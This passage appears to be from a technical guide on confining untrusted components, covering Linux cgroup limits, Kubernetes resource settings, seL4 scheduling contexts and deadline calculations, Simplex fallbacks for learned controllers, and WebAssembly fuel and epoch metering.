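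The page cache, by contrast, can make the plugin appear to need more memory than it does. If the plugin reads 50 GB of log files, the kernel keeps as much of them in memory as the limits allow, so the plugin appears to need 6 GiB when its own data may take up only 300 MB. The file memory.stat lists the program's own data as "anon" and cached file data as "file". The "file" figure also includes memory shared between processes and files in tmpfs, a file system held in memory. The kernel cannot simply drop either, so the owner should subtract the "shmem" figure, which covers both, to see how much cached data is easy to reclaim.

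Even the remaining cache may be useful. If the plugin reads the same files repeatedly, it will slow down when the kernel drops them from the cache. The counter workingset_refault_file records how often the kernel has reloaded cached file data after dropping it. If the counter rises quickly, the plugin would benefit from more memory. A plugin that reads each file only once can run just as well with less.

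### Disk traffic: io.weight and io.max

Like cpu.weight, io.weight divides disk time among busy cgroups in proportion to their weights and lets any cgroup use disk time the others aren't using. It may have no effect at first, because the kernel's main mechanism for enforcing it, a model that estimates how much disk time each operation takes, is off until the administrator enables it for each device. The administrator can instead use BFQ, a disk scheduler with its own support for weights.

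The hard limit, io.max, works on every device without that step. It caps bytes per second and operations per second, separately for reading and writing, and the kernel delays any operation that would exceed a cap, though it allows short bursts. The plugin needs both caps. A limit of 100 MB per second still permits more than 24,000 reads of 4 KiB per second, which may be more than the disk can manage. Adding a limit of 2,000 operations per second reduces those small reads to about 8 MB per second, while a plugin that reads a megabyte at a time can still read at the full 100 MB per second.

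A disk recovers more slowly than a processor from a flood of requests, because the kernel cannot withdraw a write that the device has already started. This favours a hard limit on an unverified plugin's disk use, even where I/O weights work. However, the limit wastes capacity when the service is not using the disk.

Neither file limits how much disk space the plugin uses. Writing at 100 MB per second, it would fill a terabyte in under three hours. The owner needs a separate disk quota, such as the project quotas that the ext4 and XFS file systems can apply to a directory.

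### Process slots: pids.max

The process controller has only a hard limit. It counts every thread in the cgroup, including the main thread of each process, so 8 processes with 16 threads each use up a limit of 128. At the limit, attempts to fork or start a new thread fail. A soft limit would be of little use, because the kernel cannot take a slot back without killing whatever occupies it.

After a fork bomb reaches the process limit, its processes keep trying to fork and use as much processor time as they can. But they share the plugin's CPU weight, so an administrator still has three quarters of the processor time on a busy machine, and plenty of free process slots, to stop them. Writing 1 to `cgroup.kill` ends every process in the cgroup, even if some are forking at the time.

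The owner can find a suitable limit by running the plugin on realistic work and reading pids.peak, which records the highest count so far. The file memory.peak records the highest memory use.

### Per-process limits

Unix systems had resource limits, or rlimits, long before Linux had cgroups. The kernel applies most of them to individual processes. Each rlimit has a soft limit, which is the value in force, and a hard limit, which is the highest soft limit the process may set for itself. A process can lower its hard limit, but according to the GNU C Library manual, only the superuser can raise one.

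The limit on processor time counts the seconds one process has spent running. According to the Linux manual page *getrlimit(2)*, when the process reaches the soft limit, the kernel sends it a signal that the process can catch and ignore. The kernel repeats the signal once per second of processor time until the process reaches the hard limit, and then kills it.

A component that creates processes can defeat most of these limits. Each new process inherits its parent's limits, but its usage is counted separately. If the plugin has 60 seconds of processor time per process, it can start a successor after 59 seconds and continue indefinitely. If each process may have 1 GiB of data, 32 processes can fill the example machine. Adding a cap on the number of processes bounds the total, but may require a limit on each process that is too small to be useful. To keep 128 processes within 8 GiB, the owner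 would have to limit each one to 64 MiB, which would prevent the plugin from running even one process that needs 2 GiB. A cgroup limit of 8 GiB applies to the processes' combined memory, so it allows either 128 small processes or a single 2 GiB process.

RLIMIT_NPROC, the per-user process limit from the litellm incident, does count a user's processes together. It suits a plugin only if the plugin has its own user ID, and Debian's edition of the manual page says the kernel does not enforce it for processes with certain administrative privileges. GNU's *Limiting Resource Usage* describes another rlimit, for physical memory, as a guide, and says the system may give a process more when it has memory to spare.

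Rlimits are still worth setting where cgroups have no equivalent. They cap the number of files a process can have open and the size of the memory dump it leaves after a crash. Setting the dump size limit to zero keeps a plugin that crashes repeatedly from filling the disk.

### What Kubernetes does with requests and limits

Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, writes most of these cgroup files itself. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs and usually confined by its own namespaces and cgroup. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and an agent called the kubelet manages the pods on each machine. Owners can give each container a request and a limit for processor time and for memory.

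A pod's request mainly determines where it can run. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains that the scheduler adds up the requests of the pods on a machine and does not place another pod there if the total would exceed the machine's capacity, even when the machine is almost idle. The scheduler ignores limits, so the limits of the pods on a machine can add up to more than its capacity.

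| What the owner writes | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| CPU request of 1 | Placement, then a cpu.weight of 39 or 102 |
| CPU limit of 500m (half a core) | cpu.max of "50000 100000" |
| Memory request of 4 GiB | Placement, then memory.low or memory.min if the operator has turned this on |
| Memory limit of 8 GiB | memory.max |
| Limit on temporary disk space | No cgroup file; the kubelet measures use and removes the pod |
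| Quota for a namespace | No cgroup file; Kubernetes checks it when somebody creates a pod |

A CPU limit of 500m, or half a core, produces the same cap that made the plugin wait 87.5 ms. The owner may never see the period, because the setting does not specify one.

A request of 1 CPU can produce either of two weights because the conversion has changed. Kubernetes dates from version 1 of cgroups, in which one CPU corresponded to the default weight of 1,024. The first conversion to version 2 turned this into 39, although the new default was 100, so pods lost priority to the machine's other services. Kubernetes' *New Conversion from cgroup v1 CPU Shares to v2 CPU Weight* (2026) describes a replacement formula that gives 102. The software that starts containers applies the new formula from version 1.3.2 of runc and version 1.23 of crun, so machines running different versions can give the same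 pod different weights. A draft Kubernetes guide describes a small machine where all the pods together had a weight of 37, against 100 for system services. If both groups were busy and nothing else was running, the pods would get 27% of the processor time.

The same guide explains why Kubernetes puts no processor cap on the cgroup that contains all the pods. With a cap, a background pod could use up the shared allowance while an important pod was idle, and the important pod would then have to wait for the next period. For the same reason, the owner of the example machine should avoid capping any cgroup that contains both the service and the plugin. The guide also advises against CPU limits on most of the less important pods, because the limits would stop those pods from using idle processor time.

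Memory protection took longer to arrive. In 2023, Kubernetes' developers planned to apply memory.high widely, but tests showed that a container allocating large amounts of memory could get stuck at that limit indefinitely. The kernel kept reclaiming memory and the container kept using it up, so the container neither finished its work nor reached memory.max, where the kernel would have killed it. Kubernetes' *KEP-2570* (2021), the design document for the feature, attributes the problem to kernels older than 5.9. Kubernetes (2026) turned the feature on by default in version 1.37, released in August, but it does not set memory.high unless the operator chooses a throttling factor. With a factor of 0.9, a container that requests 4 GiB and has a limit of 8 GiB starts to slow down at 4 + 0.9 × (8 − 4) = 7.6 GiB.

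The operator also has to opt in to protection for requested memory. A pod whose requests all equal its limits then gets hard protection through memory.min, and other pods with a memory request get softer protection through memory.low. An earlier version used memory.min for both. Kubernetes (2026) gives the example of a machine with 8 GiB of memory where pods in the second group requested 7 GiB. Under the earlier version, the kernel could not have reclaimed any of that 7 GiB, which would have left little memory for the kernel itself and the system services.

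A pod with no requests or limits belongs to the BestEffort class. The whole class shares a CPU weight of 1 and gets little more processor time than the other pods leave over, which suits an unverified plugin well. However, the pod also has no memory.max, which is dangerous because it can use all the memory on the machine. The kubelet tries to remove such pods before memory runs out, but a sudden allocation can exhaust memory before it reacts. An owner who wants to keep the low CPU priority but cap memory use can set a memory limit and leave out both the CPU request and the CPU limit.

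If a container has a limit but no request, Kubernetes normally copies the limit into the request, so leaving out only the request does not reduce what the container reserves. For example, a plugin with a CPU limit of 4 and no request takes up half of an 8-core machine in the scheduler's calculations and gets the CPU weight of a component that needs 4 cores.

Kubernetes also lets an administrator set a quota on a namespace, a named division of a cluster that might hold one team's pods. These namespaces are unrelated to the kernel's namespaces. If the quota caps the team's total memory limits at 64 GiB, Kubernetes accepts eight pods with limits of 8 GiB each and rejects a ninth. The quota has no matching cgroup because the pods may run on different machines. Kubernetes only checks the limits that the pods declare, and each machine's kernel enforces them. A quota on temporary disk space does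 not apply to pods that declare no limit for it.

Ordinary Kubernetes requests and limits don't cover disk bandwidth or process slots. Each machine's operator can set a process limit for its pods in the kubelet's configuration. Without one, a plugin can still exhaust the machine's process slots, even if its pod has careful CPU and memory limits. On the machine in the draft guide, the limit for all pods combined was 4,194,304 processes.

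Owners can change the limits of a running pod. When raising limits, Kubernetes enlarges the pod's cgroup before those of its containers, and when lowering them it shrinks the containers' cgroups first, so the containers' limits never exceed the pod's (Kubernetes, 2026). Anyone who adjusts a cgroup tree by hand should use the same order. Machines that still use version 1 of cgroups don't support changing a running pod's limits. Kubernetes has announced that support for version 1 will end, and since Kubernetes 1.35 the kubelet does not start on those machines unless the operator overrides the check (Kubernetes, 2026).

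### Common misconfigurations

Most mistakes in these settings produce no error message. The kernel accepts the value, and the problem shows up later in a counter or as unexplained slowness.

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Swap left unlimited | memory.current stays level at the limit while memory.swap.current climbs |
| Page cache mistaken for program memory | memory.current is near the limit, but in memory.stat "file" is large, and "anon" and "shmem" are small |
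| Processor cap too tight for the number of threads | Average use is below the cap, yet nr_throttled in cpu.stat keeps rising |
| Cap on a parent cgroup slows its children | throttled_usec rises in the child's cpu.stat.local but not in its cpu.stat |
| io.weight set without a mechanism to enforce it | The device has no "enable=1" in io.cost.qos and does not use BFQ |
| Buffered writes escape io.max | The disk is busy writing, but the plugin's io.stat shows few bytes written |
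| More memory promised under memory.low than the machine can protect | The "low" count in memory.events rises |
| pids.max set without allowing for threads | The "max" count in pids.events rises although the plugin has few processes |
| Plugin moved into its cgroup after it started | memory.current is far below the memory its processes hold |
| Kubernetes memory request written as "400m" | The scheduler reserves almost nothing for the pod |

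The last mistake is using the suffix "m", which means a thousandth, for memory. It is correct for processor time, where 400m is 0.4 of a core, but 400m of memory is 0.4 bytes. The owner probably meant 400Mi, or 400 mebibytes. A pod that requests 400m of memory fits on any machine, but it always uses more than it requested, so the kubelet is likely to remove it when memory runs short.

Buffered writes bypass the limit on some file systems. A program's write normally goes into the page cache first, and the kernel sends it to disk later. The kernel can charge that later write to the right cgroup on ext2, ext4, btrfs, f2fs and XFS. On any other file system, it charges the root cgroup, which has no limits.

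A plugin that always has work to do will reach its processor cap in nearly every period, so a rising nr_throttled can simply mean that the cap is working. A rising count suggests a poorly set cap when average use is low, because the plugin is then waiting for processor time during its bursts and leaving part of its allowance unused between them.

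## Guaranteeing time to a verified component beside an unverified one

A component that controls a machine needs its processor time by a deadline, whereas a plugin and a web service can share a processor well enough if each gets its fraction of the time over a second or so. Suppose one processor core on a drone runs a verified flight controller, which has to complete 4 ms of work in every 20 ms, and an unverified radio driver. The driver has higher priority, so it interrupts the controller whenever it has work to do, and the owner caps it at 30% of the core. The controller needs 20%, which leaves half the core spare.

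The controller can still miss its deadline, because 30% can mean several things:

| Cap on the driver | Longest time the controller takes to finish its 4 ms |
|---|---|
| 3 ms per 10 ms | 7 ms |
| 30 ms per 100 ms | 34 ms |
| 300 ms per second | 304 ms |
| None | No bound |

All three caps allow the same average use, but only the one with the shortest period keeps the controller within 20 ms. Without a cap, a driver stuck in a loop never releases the core.

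Giving the controller the higher priority works if its bursts are short, but Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 ms of processing in every 100 ms. At top priority, the loop would shut out the network driver for 20 ms at a time, and the system could lose packets. Heiser instead lets the driver interrupt the loop because the driver's work is more urgent, and protects the more important loop by limiting the driver to 2 microseconds in every 10. The driver then takes at most a fifth of the core, and the loop finishes in 25 ms.

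### The deadline calculation

Let the controller need *C* of processor time, and let the driver have a budget *Q* in each period *P*. If the driver can never use more than *Q* in any stretch of time of length *P*, the controller's longest response time *R* is the smallest solution of

*R* = *C* + ⌈*R*/*P*⌉ · *Q*

where ⌈*R*/*P*⌉ is *R*/*P* rounded up, the number of budgets the driver can spend while the controller is trying to finish. For the drone, a first guess of 4 ms gives 4 + 3 = 7 ms. Putting 7 ms back into the formula gives 7 ms again, so that is the answer.

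A budget that refills at fixed times does not meet the condition. If the refills come at 0, 10 and 20 ms, the driver can stay idle until 7 ms, run until 10 ms, receive a new budget and run until 13 ms. It has then used 6 ms in a row without exceeding its allowance in either period. A controller that became ready at 7 ms starts at 13 ms and finishes at 17 ms, so it takes 10 ms instead of 7.

Linux's cpu.max refills a component's budget at fixed times, so the component can save its budget until late in one period and run it back to back with the next. Real-time researchers call this kind of budget a deferrable server, and *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) lists one in Xen, a widely used hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine). The controller meets its 20 ms deadline whether or not the driver can save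 its budget, but it would miss an 8 ms deadline if the driver could run two budgets back to back. The owner can also add less work to the controller if the driver can save its budget, because the controller then has time for 11 ms of work within 20 ms instead of 14 ms.

The result holds only if the figure for *C* is accurate. If another core floods the memory system with requests and the controller's 4 ms of work takes 8 ms, the controller's response time rises to 14 ms, even though the driver has kept to its budget.

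### Mixed criticality

Engineers call a computer like the drone's a mixed-criticality system because its components differ in criticality, which is how severe the consequences are if a component fails. *Scheduling-Context Capabilities* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an autonomous aircraft that detects obstacles and plans a route. A failure of obstacle detection can destroy the aircraft, while a failure of route planning only leads to a worse route. When components share a processor, a critical component's correct operation must not depend on the correctness of a less critical one (*Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, 2025).

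Separate computers satisfy that rule, but they add weight and wiring and use more power. Lyons (2018) explains in *Mixed-Criticality Scheduling and Resource Sharing for High-Assurance Operating Systems* that if components share a computer without sufficient isolation, all the software on it has to meet the standard of its most critical part, and the highest standards require expensive independent certification. With good isolation, the owner can leave the radio driver unverified.

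Aircraft makers usually guarantee time to a verified component with a fixed timetable. A verified controller, for example, might run during the first 4 ms of every 20 ms, and the other components during the remaining 16 ms. This is easy to check, but a radio packet that arrives just as the controller's slot begins has to wait 4 ms, and any part of the slot that the controller doesn't need is wasted.

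The waste can be large because the slot has to cover the worst case. Lyons and colleagues point out that a safe bound on a program's running time can be orders of magnitude above the typical time, partly because modern processors with caches are hard to analyse. Steve Vestal, a real-time systems researcher, proposed giving each task several estimates of its worst-case running time, with more cautious estimates for more critical levels. The system schedules tasks using the optimistic estimates, and drops or delays less critical work if a critical task overruns.

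Suppose the 4 ms for the flight controller comes from testing, while its developers can prove only a bound of 15 ms. With the driver running, 15 ms of work could take 24 ms, which is too long. The owner could cut the driver to 2 ms per 10 ms, which would reduce this to 19 ms, but the driver would permanently lose a third of its time to guard against something that may never happen. Under Vestal's scheme, the driver keeps its 3 ms, and the system suspends it only if the controller uses up 4 ms without finishing. This happens at most 7 ms after the controller becomes ready, so the remaining 11 ms of work ends by 18 ms, in time. If the driver could run two budgets back to back, the controller might not use up its 4 ms until 10 ms, and it would finish at 21 ms, too late.

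Few products work this way. The hypervisors in *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* rely on simpler methods, such as fixed timetables, fixed priorities, deferrable servers and a separate core for each component.

### How seL4 allocates memory

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that does very little itself and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. It has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, few enough for its developers to prove mathematically that the code does what its specification requires. Like KeyKOS, it lets a program act on something only through an unforgeable reference, which seL4 calls a capability.

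At start-up, seL4 keeps the memory it needs for its own fixed data and gives the first program capabilities to all the rest. That program divides the memory among the others. The kernel has no reserve, so a component must supply the memory for any kernel object it creates. To create a thread, a component converts some of its free memory into a thread control block, the kernel's record of that thread. To create an address space, it converts some into page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory.

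This limits the damage a fork bomb can do. On Linux, an owner who has set memory limits but forgotten pids.max is still exposed to one. On seL4, a component with 4 MiB of memory can create threads until it runs out, but no other component loses any memory. Its owner can then revoke the original capability, which cancels everything derived from it and frees the memory. According to Heiser, a component therefore cannot mount a denial-of-service attack on the rest of the system through memory. This applies to the amount of memory, but not to the speed of access to it.

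### Scheduling contexts

Processor time needs different treatment, because it is useless to the flight controller after the deadline. KeyKOS meters entitled a program to an amount of time but did not guarantee when the program would receive it. Lyons and colleagues therefore added scheduling contexts to seL4, each of which holds a budget and a period. A thread cannot run without a scheduling context. If it uses up its budget, it stops until some of the budget is replenished, whatever its priority.

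Any component with free memory can create a scheduling context, but a new context has a budget of zero. Only a program that holds a special capability for a processor core can set budgets on that core. If the unverified driver creates a hundred scheduling contexts, it therefore still has only its assigned 3 ms. A separate rule stops it from raising its own priority.

The kernel prevents back-to-back budgets by enforcing a sliding window, so a thread can never use more than its budget in any interval as long as its period. If the driver runs from 7 to 10 ms, it gets those 3 ms back at 17 ms, not at 10. When something interrupts the driver after 1 ms, the kernel must record the used and unused parts separately, because they become available at different times. The smallest scheduling context takes 256 bytes and has room for 8 or 10 of these records, depending on the processor. If a thread's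 budget breaks into more pieces than its context can hold, the kernel discards the excess. A component that other threads interrupt often may therefore get less than its budget.

The kernel does not check whether the budgets on a core add up to more than the core can supply. Lyons and colleagues left that check to the system's designer because critical components seldom use all the time they reserve, and a strict check would leave the unused time idle. Fixed priorities determine which threads run late when a core is overcommitted. If threads that run more often have higher priority, and the threads above a certain priority together need less than about 69% of the core, those threads all meet their deadlines regardless of what the others do. The driver and the controller together need 50%, so the owner can give the lower-priority components budgets that add up to any amount, and only those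 components will run late in an overload.

### Lending time to a shared server

The controller cannot be completely separate from everything else. It might read the drone's next waypoint from a small server that the radio driver also updates. If that server had its own budget, the driver could send it requests until the budget ran out, and the controller would have to wait.

seL4 lets the designer build the server without a scheduling context, so it can run only on borrowed time. When a client calls it, the kernel passes the client's scheduling context along with the request, and the context returns to the client with the reply. If the server has to call another server, the context moves on again in the same way. Resource containers charged the right client only if the server switched accounts at the right moment, whereas here the kernel makes the switch as part of the call.

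The designer also gives the server the priority of its highest-priority client, so that no client can interrupt another's request. This can delay the controller. Suppose an unverified logging component, with lower priority than the controller and a budget of 2 ms per 50 ms, is using the server when the controller becomes ready. The controller may wait up to 2 ms, which raises its response time from 7 ms to 9 ms. The driver adds no more delay, because the formula already counts all of its 3 ms.

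If a client's budget runs out in the middle of a request, the server stops, and the kernel can notify a handler that decides what to do. The designer has to provide this handler whenever clients of different criticality share a server. Otherwise, the controller could be stuck waiting for the server until the other client's budget refills.

### Measured overheads and isolation

Lyons and colleagues compared the new kernel with ordinary seL4 on a 3.1 GHz Intel desktop processor and a 1 GHz Arm board. The table lists average times in processor cycles, before and after the change.

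| Operation | Intel | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Call a server | 448 → 455 | 288 → 350 |
| Reply and wait for the next request | 431 → 450 | 313 → 339 |
| Respond to an interrupt | 1,144 → 1,245 | 1,604 → 1,813 |
| Wake a higher-priority thread | 1,512 → 2,100 | 1,910 → 2,778 |

The last operation became about 40% slower because the kernel has to reprogram the hardware timer and work out when the budget refills. Calls avoid most of that extra work because the server continues on the client's budget. In a test, Redis, an in-memory database, performed 138,700 operations per second on the old kernel and 138,500 on the new one, which is no real difference.

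These costs limit how short a period can be. Waking a thread took 2.8 microseconds on the Arm board, more than the whole budget in Heiser's example of 2 microseconds in every 10. On the Intel processor it took about 0.7 microseconds. The drone's budgets are in milliseconds, so the overhead hardly matters there.

To test isolation, Lyons and colleagues ran a Linux virtual machine at high priority, with a program inside it that used all the processor time it could get. A lower-priority server on the same core echoed network packets. With a 10 ms period, the longest packet delay matched Linux's budget at every setting from 1 to 9 ms. At 10 ms, Linux had the whole core and the delays grew out of control. This confirms that the budget bounds the delay, but it is a mild test of the sliding window, because a program that is always ready to run uses each budget as soon as it arrives and never has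 any to save for a double burst.

Another test imitated Vestal's scheme with three programs, which recognised images, compressed images and played music, in descending order of criticality. All three met their deadlines while there was enough time for all of them. When the compressor's work increased, the two image programs received higher priority, and only the music player ran late, missing 48 deadlines. When the recogniser's work increased as well, the recogniser still missed no deadlines, while the compressor missed 89. The kernel took less than 2 microseconds to switch the priorities of eight threads on the Intel machine and about 12 on the Arm board. Either time would fit easily within the 2 ms that the flight controller had to spare after its emergency.

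### What the proofs cover

seL4's developers completed the original proof of its code in July 2009, long before the kernel had scheduling contexts. The version with budgets is a separate configuration that needs its own proof. In March 2026, Heiser still expected that proof in 2027. It arrived sooner for one type of processor: the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that Proofcraft, a verification company, has proved that the configuration's code matches its specification on RISC-V processors. Proofcraft will adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm next.

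The proof rules out, for example, a coding error that gives a thread more time than the specification allows. It does not show that a particular flight controller will meet its deadline, which also depends on the budgets, the priorities and the running times of the programs and the kernel. Researchers have calculated the kernel's worst-case running time, first for Arm processors that are now mostly obsolete and more recently for open-source 64-bit RISC-V designs. A formal proof that critical components run on time would have to combine all of this. *seL4 Research Update* (Heiser, 2022) listed that work as not started. For now, an engineer has to do a separate calculation, like the one for the drone, and rely on its assumptions.

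The proofs also apply to only one core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proof for multicore systems, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel, for the third quarter of 2028. According to the Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration covers start-up or the hardware that restricts which memory a device can access. The lack of coverage for that hardware matters for the radio because a faulty driver can misuse its device as well as the processor. In 2026, seL4 version 17.0.0 fixed security-relevant bugs in code outside the proofs, both in unverified configurations and in unproved parts of verified ones. The AI company Anthropic had reported several of them.

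*Trust Nothing* (Ackermann and Bugiel, 2026) describes a system designed to work without a trusted kernel. It divides the operating system into small, mutually distrusting components, including the scheduler, and isolates them with modified hardware. If the scheduler becomes malicious, critical services still run because the hardware triggers them with interrupts that software cannot block. The prototype aims only at soft real-time work, in which an occasional late result is tolerable, so it does not yet meet the needs of a flight controller.

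### Passing time between schedulers

A fixed budget is hard to choose for a driver whose workload depends on other components. A small budget for the radio driver slows down a large download, while a large budget means the driver can interfere more with the controller. Lending the driver its client's time for the duration of a call does not fully solve this, because a reply from the network may arrive long after the call has ended, when the driver no longer has the client's scheduling context.

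In *Temporal Capabilities*, Gadepalli, Gifford and colleagues attach processor time to the work it is used for. A temporal capability holds a number of processor cycles and has no period, so it never refills by itself. A component that requests a download transfers some of its cycles to the driver with the request. The driver spends them when the packets arrive, and once they are gone, it cannot interrupt any component on the requester's behalf. A trusted component with an unlimited supply gives the others new cycles as they use theirs up.

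Each subsystem in this design can have its own scheduler, so no single list of priorities applies to the whole machine. A temporal capability therefore carries a priority from every scheduler that helped supply its time. When an interrupt arrives, the driver may displace the running thread only if none of those schedulers gives the driver's time a lower priority than the thread's. Suppose the flight controller gives the driver 1 ms at high priority to receive position data. The driver can then interrupt the controller for up to 1 ms, so the controller's designer has to allow for only that much delay.

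Combining time from different sources is risky. If an unimportant logging component adds another 1 ms to the same temporal capability, all 2 ms take the lower of the two priorities, and the driver may no longer be able to interrupt anything on the controller's behalf. An unverified component could therefore weaken a service by giving it time. Gadepalli and colleagues advise using a separate temporal capability for each source where this matters.

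In tests with virtual machines that shared one machine for input and output, temporal capabilities met the deadlines of a real-time subsystem and kept throughput high for ordinary work. Neither priorities nor carefully chosen fixed budgets achieved both. For the drone, a scheduling context is simpler, because a limit of 3 ms in any 10 ms can be used directly in the deadline formula. Temporal capabilities give the same bound only if whatever hands out the time follows an equally strict rule.

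### Learned controllers with a simple fallback

A controller trained by machine learning may fly an aircraft better than a hand-written one, but its developers usually cannot verify it. The Simplex architecture allows such a controller to be used anyway. Lui Sha, who helped develop the architecture, described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex, unverified controller normally operates the machine, while a simple, verified one is ready to take over. A verified check runs at regular intervals and switches control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose new flight-control software had to stay within limits that a second controller, based on the older 747's, could handle.

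Budgets are essential here because the check is useless if the learned controller can delay it. Suppose the learned controller replaces the radio driver in the earlier example, with a budget of 3 ms every 10 ms and the higher priority. The verified component spends its 4 ms reading the sensors, checking the state and, if necessary, calculating a command. It reads the sensors every 20 ms and acts within 7 ms. If it leaves the learned controller in charge at one check, its next intervention may not take effect until *L* = 27 ms later.

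The size of the safe region depends on that delay. Suppose the drone is flying towards a wall at speed *v*, can accelerate at up to *a* and can brake at *b*. The simple controller only has to brake. To allow for the learned controller accelerating until the last moment, the distance to the wall must be at least

*vL* + ½*aL*² + (*v* + *aL*)² / 2*b*

At 10 metres per second, with *a* and *b* both 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 10 metres to stop and the check has to intervene at about 10.55 metres. If the learned controller could run two budgets back to back, the delay would be 30 ms and the intervention distance 10.61 metres. A delay of one second would raise that distance to 35 metres, and no distance would be safe if the delay had no bound.

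The learned controller must also have no direct access to the motors. It sends its commands to the verified component, which passes them on or replaces them.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2019) built a quadcopter system along these lines, called ContainerDrone. They ran the untrusted controller in a container and limited which processor cores it could use and how much time it got on them. They also limited its memory bandwidth, because a program on one core can slow down a controller on another by making heavy use of the memory they share. A monitor outside the container checked the untrusted controller's messages and switched to a safety controller when they broke its rules. Chen and colleagues reported that the drone withstood attacks on its processor time, memory and communication channel. Those tests support combining limits with a fallback on one small aircraft, but they do not prove that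 the safety controller always runs in time.

In the original architecture, the learned controller often stayed off once the simple one had taken over. Phan and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way for a neural network to regain control after the danger had passed, and retrained it on the situations where it had failed. They tested this on a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas. Retraining makes takeovers rarer, but the system's safety still depends on the check and the simple controller. Certification is less advanced, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) mention that a committee of SAE, an engineering standards body, is still developing guidance for machine learning aboard aircraft.

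Simplex requires a fallback simple enough to verify and a safe region that a program can check in a few milliseconds. The drone has both, because a few measurements describe its situation and its motion is predictable from physics. Some learned software meets these requirements even more easily. If a model only decides which data to keep in a cache, a bad choice slows the system but never produces a wrong answer, so the system can switch to a conventional rule whenever the model exceeds its budget.

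Many AI tasks have no safe fallback equivalent to braking. If an AI agent that edits a company's code or answers its email stops halfway, it may leave the program broken or a customer without a reply. There is also no short calculation to show that the agent's next edit or message can be corrected afterwards. A budget can still keep such an agent from delaying other components, but no verified controller is available to finish its work.

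## Metering code inside a language runtime

The limits described so far work only if each component runs in its own process or thread. Many programs instead load plugins into their own process, because separate processes use more memory and take longer to exchange data. Databases often run customers' functions this way, and some AI agents run their tools this way. The operating system then measures only the combined usage, as it did for the web servers that handled many clients in one process. If one plugin loops forever, a cgroup can only slow down the whole process.

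The host, the program that loads the plugins, therefore has to limit them itself. It can do this through the language runtime, which prepares and runs their code. The runtime handles all of the code before any of it runs, so it can insert checks or refuse to run the code.

### Counting instructions with WebAssembly fuel

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers for C, Rust and many other languages can produce. Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, translates it into machine code and can meter it with a counter called fuel:

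1. The host gives the component some fuel. A component starts with none, so the host cannot skip this step.
2. During translation, the runtime divides the code into blocks, which are stretches of instructions with no jumps in or out, and adds up the price of each block.
3. It inserts code into each block that updates the counter by that block's price.
4. At function entries and loop heads, it inserts a comparison between the counter and the limit.
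5. When the fuel runs out, the component either traps, which ends the run for good, or pauses and returns control to the host, which can add fuel and resume it.

Wasmtime's tests show that entering a function uses one unit, as does each ordinary instruction, while the markers that open a block or a loop use none. A function with two set-up instructions and a five-instruction loop that runs ten times uses 1 + 2 + 5 × 10 = 53 units.

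Now suppose that the loop has ten instructions and never ends, and that the host has supplied one million units.

| Turns completed | Fuel used | Fuel left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 999,997 |
| 1 | 13 | 999,987 |
| 99,999 | 999,993 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,003 | None |

After 99,999 turns of the loop, the component has too little fuel left for another full turn. A runtime that only checks whether any fuel is left allows one more turn and stops the loop three units over the limit. If the runtime instead deducts the fuel for each turn in advance, it stops the loop at 99,999 turns. In both cases, the error is at most the fuel used by the code between two checks. On a processor that runs a billion of these instructions per second, the whole run takes about a millisecond.

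The main attraction of fuel is repeatability. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* explains that the same program with the same fuel always stops at the same place, unless something else makes it behave differently. Memory can cause such a difference, because a request for more may succeed on one machine and fail on another. For runs that must match exactly, Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* suggests allocating each component's maximum memory before it starts.

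In 2022, a contributor who goes by pepyakin found that metering slowed a set of small benchmarks by 24–34%. Alex Crichton, one of Wasmtime's maintainers, thought that most of the slowdown came from reading and writing the counter in memory, not from comparing it with the limit. When pepyakin removed the comparison, the slowdown fell to 10–25%, so the comparison mattered more than Crichton had expected, but the counter still slowed the code substantially. A prototype that kept the counter in a processor register and checked it against the limit only when an occasional outside signal arrived had a slowdown of only about 5%. That version stops a component late, which is acceptable only if the host discards everything done by a component that exceeds its limit.

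Wasmtime already avoids some updates to its fuel counter. In a discussion started by Dayal's *Feature request* (2025), Crichton recalled that the runtime adds up the fuel used by several instructions and updates the counter only before one with an outside effect, such as a write to memory. According to Wasmtime's current documentation, the fuel reading may be wrong if a component crashes, although the limit still holds. A host that bills by fuel should therefore not rely on the reading after a crash.

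### Checking a clock with epochs

If the host only needs to stop runaway code, it can use a clock instead of fuel. In Wasmtime, the host keeps a shared counter, the epoch, which it increases at regular intervals, such as every 10 ms, and it gives each component a deadline as a value of that counter. The runtime inserts a check at every function entry and loop head, and the component stops or pauses when the epoch reaches its deadline. Each check only reads a number that rarely changes, whereas fuel metering has to keep updating its counter as the component runs.

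The first tick can arrive at any moment after the component starts, so a deadline *k* ticks ahead, with ticks *T* apart, allows between (*k* − 1)*T* and *kT* of running time. If each iteration of the example loop takes 10 nanoseconds, a deadline of one 10 ms tick allows between zero and about a million iterations, and a deadline of two ticks allows between about one and two million. The host should advance the epoch from a separate thread, because a timer that shares a thread with the looping component will never run.

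Epochs are a poor basis for billing because they measure elapsed time. In a Bytecode Alliance (2024) discussion, the developers pointed out that a customer who pays for elapsed time gets an unpredictable amount of work.

Estimates of the overhead vary with the program. *Interrupting Wasm Execution* puts it at around 10%, while Wasmtime's documentation gives 14.4% for SpiderMonkey, a JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly. The documentation also mentions measurements in which code ran two to three times as fast with epochs as with fuel, a much wider gap than pepyakin's figures suggest. Fuel probably slows code with many short blocks the most, because such code updates the counter more often for the same amount of work.

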